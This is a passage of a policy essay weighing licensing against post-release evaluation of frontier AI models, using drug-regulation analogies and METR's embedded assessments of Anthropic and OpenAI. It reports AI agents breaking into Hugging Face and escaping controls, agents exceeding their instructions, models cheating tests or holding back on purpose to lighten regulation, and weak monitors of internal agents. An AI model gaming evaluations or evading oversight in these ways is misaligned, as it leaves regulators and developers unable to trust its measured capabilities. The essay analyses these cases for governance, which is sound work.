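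Patients choose to take a drug and bear most of its risk, whereas the victims of a cyberattack did not choose the attacker's model and have no doctor to weigh its benefits for them. This weakens the drug comparison but not the case for a licence, because governments license aircraft and nuclear reactors largely to protect bystanders. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on both examples. A US reactor needs separate permits for construction and operation, and must have features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that a developer might similarly have to isolate a model from outside networks and guard against its escape. Something close to such an escape happened in July.

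No trial can measure how often a model causes a rare catastrophe. If the chance were 1% for each year that a frontier model is on sale, observers would need about 300 model-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that it was no higher. With a dozen such models on sale at a time, that would take 25 years. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason, but a rare side effect harms few people before doctors notice it. Supporters of licensing can answer that nuclear regulators estimate the risk of a meltdown by combining estimates of how often each pump or valve fails, rather than by counting meltdowns. This answer works only in part, because attackers, unlike faulty valves, look for the weakest point in a system.

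Nobody can recall published weights the way a company can recall a drug from pharmacies, so a licence treats publication as a separate permission. The licence can't bind a developer in another country, so, like a delay, it protects people only until an equally capable model is free to download.

Mark and Scher conclude that licensing in the United States would also require a new statute, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules of such importance. They think a licensing system would probably survive a free-speech challenge. They worry more about speed, since agencies must write rules through slow procedures while models improve quickly. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the procedure in the statute and leaving the numbers to individual licences, which expire anyway.

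### The case against licensing

The companies that a licence covers may end up writing it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the federal framework before anyone else outside government is known to have seen it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would adopt the main state rules, override the states and strengthen CAISI. Such a law might well improve on the current arrangement, but it would also replace several regulators with one, which is easier for a large company to influence. Supporters of industry involvement are right that officials can't write sensible terms without the people who build the models, which is a good reason to publish the companies' comments.

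Secrecy gives the same companies a further advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the August briefings, so they can't prepare for rules that their largest competitors have read. In a letter co-led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), more than 25 groups from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish the framework, though they accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential.

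A published licence would still favour large firms to some extent, because an evaluation costs the same for a company of any size. Supporters reply that only a handful of developers would need one. The human attempts at long tasks would cost roughly $3 million, as estimated earlier, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. But the threshold has to rise as training becomes cheaper, or firms that can't afford a licence will gradually come to need one.

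The most serious objection is that an administration could use this power for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines one secretly naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. An administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model tells users. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) cites the Trump administration's record of retaliation against AI companies.

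Supporters of licensing usually answer that courts could prevent such abuse. The dispute over Anthropic's label as a supply-chain risk gives mixed support for that view. One federal judge ruled for the company. In a separate case under a different statute, a divided appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from defence work, even though the majority saw no reason to doubt its good intentions. LawAI criticises that court for reading the word "manipulate" so broadly that almost any design decision could count. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A licensing statute with phrases as loose as "national security risk" would invite similarly broad readings, so the wording of the triggers probably matters more than the right to sue.

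Unpredictable rules may also push customers towards models that no US licence covers. The senators write that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused to help. This supports vetted access and clear terms more than it counts against licensing itself.

Compulsory review has support among the president's allies, more than 60 of whom urged him in May to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models, Axios reports. The best argument for their proposal is that the government later stopped one release and limited another without a licensing law, using export controls and private requests. The largest developers therefore face government control either way, and a licence would set out its terms. The case for a licence is weaker for smaller firms and publishers of open weights, because the present system does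 not restrict them and a licence would be a new burden.

### Conditions other than a single score

If a licence set lighter terms for models below a 40-hour threshold, whoever chose the marking rule would in effect decide Sol's terms. Moving the threshold would not help much, because anywhere between 11 and 270 hours, some estimates for Sol would fall below it and others above.

A licence tied to METR's standard figure would also reward cheating. The figure counts each cheating run as a failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score and lighter regulation. Enough cheating could lower a model's horizon from 45 hours to 11 and let it escape the stricter terms, like the model in the earlier example that holds back on purpose. If cheating runs counted as successes instead, a developer could face strict terms merely because the test had a loophole.

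Combining several measures into one number doesn't solve this. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a score for each use of an AI system, based on its risk, alignment, effects on others, controllability and ease of audit. If the five parts had equal weight and a change in the scoring rules moved the risk part by 50 points out of 100, the total would move by 10 points. That could easily decide whether a system passed, and the total alone wouldn't show why.

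A licence can still use a time horizon as one piece of evidence, if it does so cautiously. The regulator could widen the licence's scope only when every credible marking rule puts the model on the safe side of the threshold. If the rules disagreed, the existing scope would stay in force until a better test was ready. The developer would have a reason to help evaluators write longer tasks and close loopholes, but would not face a ban because of a poor test.

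Other conditions can rest on events that outsiders can verify. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any model's escape from its developer's controls and any cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, whether or not harm results. It prefers such events to judgements about whether risk has "materially" increased, which a developer can't make with confidence. The same events would work as triggers for narrowing a licence. The list should also include near misses, since they are far more common than disasters.

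A licence can test safeguards separately. It might require that a team of experts fail to find a general jailbreak in a fixed number of hours, and that a new team repeat the attempt every month. The result depends on the team's skill, but it measures something much closer to misuse than the length of a software task. A licence can also require that a new model do no worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its instructions. OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

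Some duties are better placed on the developer than on a particular model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended in May that the government review developers, because what a system can do depends on its tools and computing power as well as on the model. Everything the company builds could be subject to requirements for security against theft, rules for internal use, and Ziosi and colleagues' three kinds of evidence from use (how customers integrate a model, what they do with it and what incidents follow). These duties would continue when one model replaced another, and no marking rule would affect them.

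Triggers based on events have a serious limit because they work only after something has happened. The regulator can respond to fraud or a contained break-in by narrowing the licence to prevent the next case. That response would be too late for a catastrophe, so protection has to come from safeguards and limits on scope that apply from the first day.

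## Evaluating a model after release

Most frontier models, including Sol after its preview, are released to the public without licence terms, and evaluation continues while people use them. Evaluators can then draw on several kinds of evidence, each of which reduces a different part of the uncertainty.

### New tasks and real users

Using longer tasks, as METR did for its November results, addresses the shortage of long tasks that let a few disputed runs change Sol's estimate so much. Evaluators still need a rule for scoring runs in which a model exploits a loophole, since that can happen in a 100-hour task too. Longer tasks also still measure skill, not harm.

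Studies of real users test whether a high score carries over to ordinary work. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes an earlier trial, with data from February to June 2025, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. Coding benchmarks at the time would have led most people to expect a speedup. But the results of METR's follow-up were unreliable, partly because some developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

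A developer's own usage records cover far more people. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If a fault affects one user in 78,000, a group of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. But someone still has to notice the fault, and only the company holds the full records. People planning an attack also have a strong reason to disguise it as ordinary work, so usage records are probably least reliable for the users regulators worry about most.

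### Incident reports

Incident reports describe actual failures, so a regulator doesn't have to infer harm from a score. One well-documented incident can establish that a kind of failure is possible. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated and published its evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a careful reader can interpret that investigation about as well as she can.

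Reports are a poor guide to how often failures happen. If a company's agents exceed their instructions 50 times a month and the company notices 20% of the cases, it reports ten. If better monitoring raises the share to 60%, it reports 30, although the agents are behaving no worse. Dmytro Syzov (2026) wrote on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that a new case of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. Closer attention may partly account for that frequency.

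Drug regulators also receive incomplete reports of harm. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Laws that require companies to report incidents reduce the reliance on their goodwill, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

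### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some dangers arise before a model is released. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

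The most detailed result of such work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

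METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement by METR's staff, who did not all agree, and it covers more than the formal statistics. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

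METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was much less sure of this. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, so a company might progress only twice as fast even if its staff work much faster.

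Inside access reduced an error that no public test could have reduced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at the first Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. The estimated range for the rate of progress, 1.3 to 3, spans a factor of 2.3, while the range for Sol's level spans a factor of 24, although a rate of progress is generally easier to estimate than one model's level.

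Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow it down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since faster AI progress could add to the danger that METR was studying, but withholding the information also helps Anthropic against its competitors. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

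### Who may redact or delay

On 15 October 2026, while that assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Syzov, six METR staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks.

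OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, beginning in early December.

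The companies control publication to different degrees.

| Work | What the company may hold back or delay |
|---|---|
| METR's October review of part of an Anthropic risk report | Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, under the October terms | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
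| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce's pilot in particular | Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The formal terms of a review don't predict how much a company will redact. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, even though it had the most power over that review. The review relied only on a report Anthropic had already written, so there was less to hide. An evaluator with deeper access will generally see more that a company wants to keep secret.

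Evaluators have gained some protection in return. METR may state publicly whether it considers one of Anthropic's redactions justified. Transluce may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models keeps the systems that outsiders know least about out of published evaluations.

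In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects their access to deepen. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

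Even short visits to a developer can be useful. Bot Mutiny reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Findings like this also help a regulator decide how much to trust the company's incident reports.

### How tests fall behind

More testing doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Bova and colleagues, whose model treats an estimate of danger as the highest level that any test detects, also used it to study how late evaluators learn that a model has crossed a threshold. Models grow more dangerous by one level per period, and k is again the sensitivity of the tests. The chance that nobody has yet detected the crossing is

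e^(−K)

where K is the sum of k over all the levels since the threshold.

In one case, danger is scored from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 up to level 6 but only 0.1 above it, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the money to build harder ones. When models reach level 6, K is 0.5, and the chance that no test has detected the crossing is e^(−K), or 61%. The next four levels add only 0.4 to K, so at level 10 the chance is still e^(−0.9), or 41%. If the sensitivity had stayed at 0.5 up to level 10, the chance would have been 8%.

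The estimate is also biased low. When k is 0.5, it settles about two levels (1/k) below the true level. The gap widens above level 6 because models keep improving but few tests detect the improvement.

When evaluators detect the crossing, they do so an average of 1.27 levels late, which is about four and a half months if one level corresponds to one doubling of time horizons. With the better tests, the average delay is about 1.5 levels. The worse tests have a shorter average delay only because they completely miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have caught late. A regulator who judged testing programmes by their average delay would therefore prefer the worse one.

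Setting the threshold above the point where testing thins out raises the chance of missing it to more than 80%. But putting all the effort into tests above the threshold gives evaluators little warning that models are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between harder tests and tests near the current frontier.

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered further gains (Benzinga, 2026). It said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's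 Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this view on 5 November, almost four months later.

Company staff working to a deadline may also dismiss an early warning of danger as a false alarm. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing.

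### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a well-known case of slow action after approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The drug was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and in March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed that it was. But 0.4% of the trial's patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older drug.

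The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, but it would have had to be remarkably protective to explain such a large difference.

FDA advisers discussed the trial in February 2001. The agency could not then order a company to change a drug's label, so it had to negotiate the warning about heart risks, which appeared only in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first strong signal. A trial of whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps had found almost twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events on rofecoxib as on placebo. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that more than 80 million people had taken the drug by then.

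Better use of existing evidence could have shortened the delay. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the trials in the order their results became available. The pooled results available by the end of 2000 already showed that patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3).

Doctors' reports were unlikely to show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, because heart attacks are already common in older people. In the polyp trial, about 1.5 in 100 patients a year had one of these events on rofecoxib, compared with 0.8 in 100 on placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have expected 0.75 cases a year instead of 0.4, a difference too small to notice. An AI model that slightly increased the amount of online fraud would be just as hard to detect from individual reports.

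Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If those cases were spread evenly over the drug's time on sale, withdrawing it at the end of 2000 would have prevented about 70% of them, or between 62,000 and 98,000. Assuming an even spread is a simplification, but the result gives an idea of how much harm can build up between a signal and a decision.

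### How much harm monitoring has to prevent

Monitoring could have limited the harm from rofecoxib because the harm built up gradually, researchers could measure it, and Merck could stop selling the drug. Monitoring is much less useful if any of these conditions fails. It can't prevent the first catastrophe from a model that goes wrong suddenly, or reveal a harm that looks like ordinary crime. And if anyone can download the weights, nobody can withdraw the model, even after a timely warning.

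The invented payoffs from earlier can be used to work out how effective monitoring has to be. Suppose general release costs 60 units when capability is high and monitoring prevents nothing, and let m be the share of that loss that monitoring does prevent. With only the low and high states, and p as the chance of high capability, continued evaluation is worth

10(1 − p) − 60p(1 − m)

The table gives the smallest m at which this matches the best of the other responses.

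| Chance that capability is high | Best of the other responses | Share of the loss monitoring must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Conditional licence | 28% |
| 20% | Access restriction | 52% |
| 40% | Access restriction | 77% |

Monitoring would make the other responses safer too, so the real requirements are higher. A regulator who mainly expects gradual harms, such as fraud, could still reasonably think monitoring would prevent half of them, but this is hard to believe of a single large cyberattack.

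### The case for and against general release

Continuing to evaluate a model after release gives up the least benefit, because any hospital or small company can immediately use the model to find flaws in its software, without an official deciding who gets access. It also produces the most evidence, including some that no laboratory can supply, such as how thousands of strangers try to get past the safeguards. This option looks best for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

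However, testing a model after release puts the public at risk. Unlike victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model, volunteers in a drug trial have consented to the risk, and an independent board can usually recommend stopping the trial early.

The findings also don't oblige anyone to act. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and is too small and too close to it socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, and METR differs in this from bank examiners, who get their powers from the law and not from the bank. But METR's involvement did achieve something, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

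Companies sometimes act without being forced. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents, though each chose how much to slow down and for how long.

### From observation to regulation

Continued evaluation would become regulation if the law gave evaluators a right of access and attached consequences to their findings. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure to withhold such criticism, and public funding would reduce it further.

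Evaluators would also need to give an unredacted report to an agency that could act on it, just as drug companies already show regulators trade secrets that their competitors never see. This arrangement would address Anthropic's concern about helping rivals without leaving METR as the only outside judge of the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests the cruder option of having Congress subpoena the full assessment.

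Secret reports to an agency can't entirely replace public evidence. Cotra argues that the science of keeping AI under human control is too young for evaluators to simply verify that a company is safe. Companies first have to learn from one another what works, and outside scientists have to be able to judge whether an evaluator did a good job, so both groups need published details. An agency could therefore review each redaction and require the company to publish anything it had no good reason to withhold.

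The agency would then need a list of findings, with the action each one requires and a deadline for it. Congress took a similar step in 2007, after rofecoxib, when it gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw an AI model, but it has no comparable team working inside developers.

Such a system would differ from a conditional licence mainly because a general release continues if nobody acts, whereas a licence lapses. The agency could narrow that difference by treating an unresolved warning as a reason for temporary safeguards. For example, it could have required Anthropic to treat its July models as having crossed the early warning threshold until a further test ruled it out.
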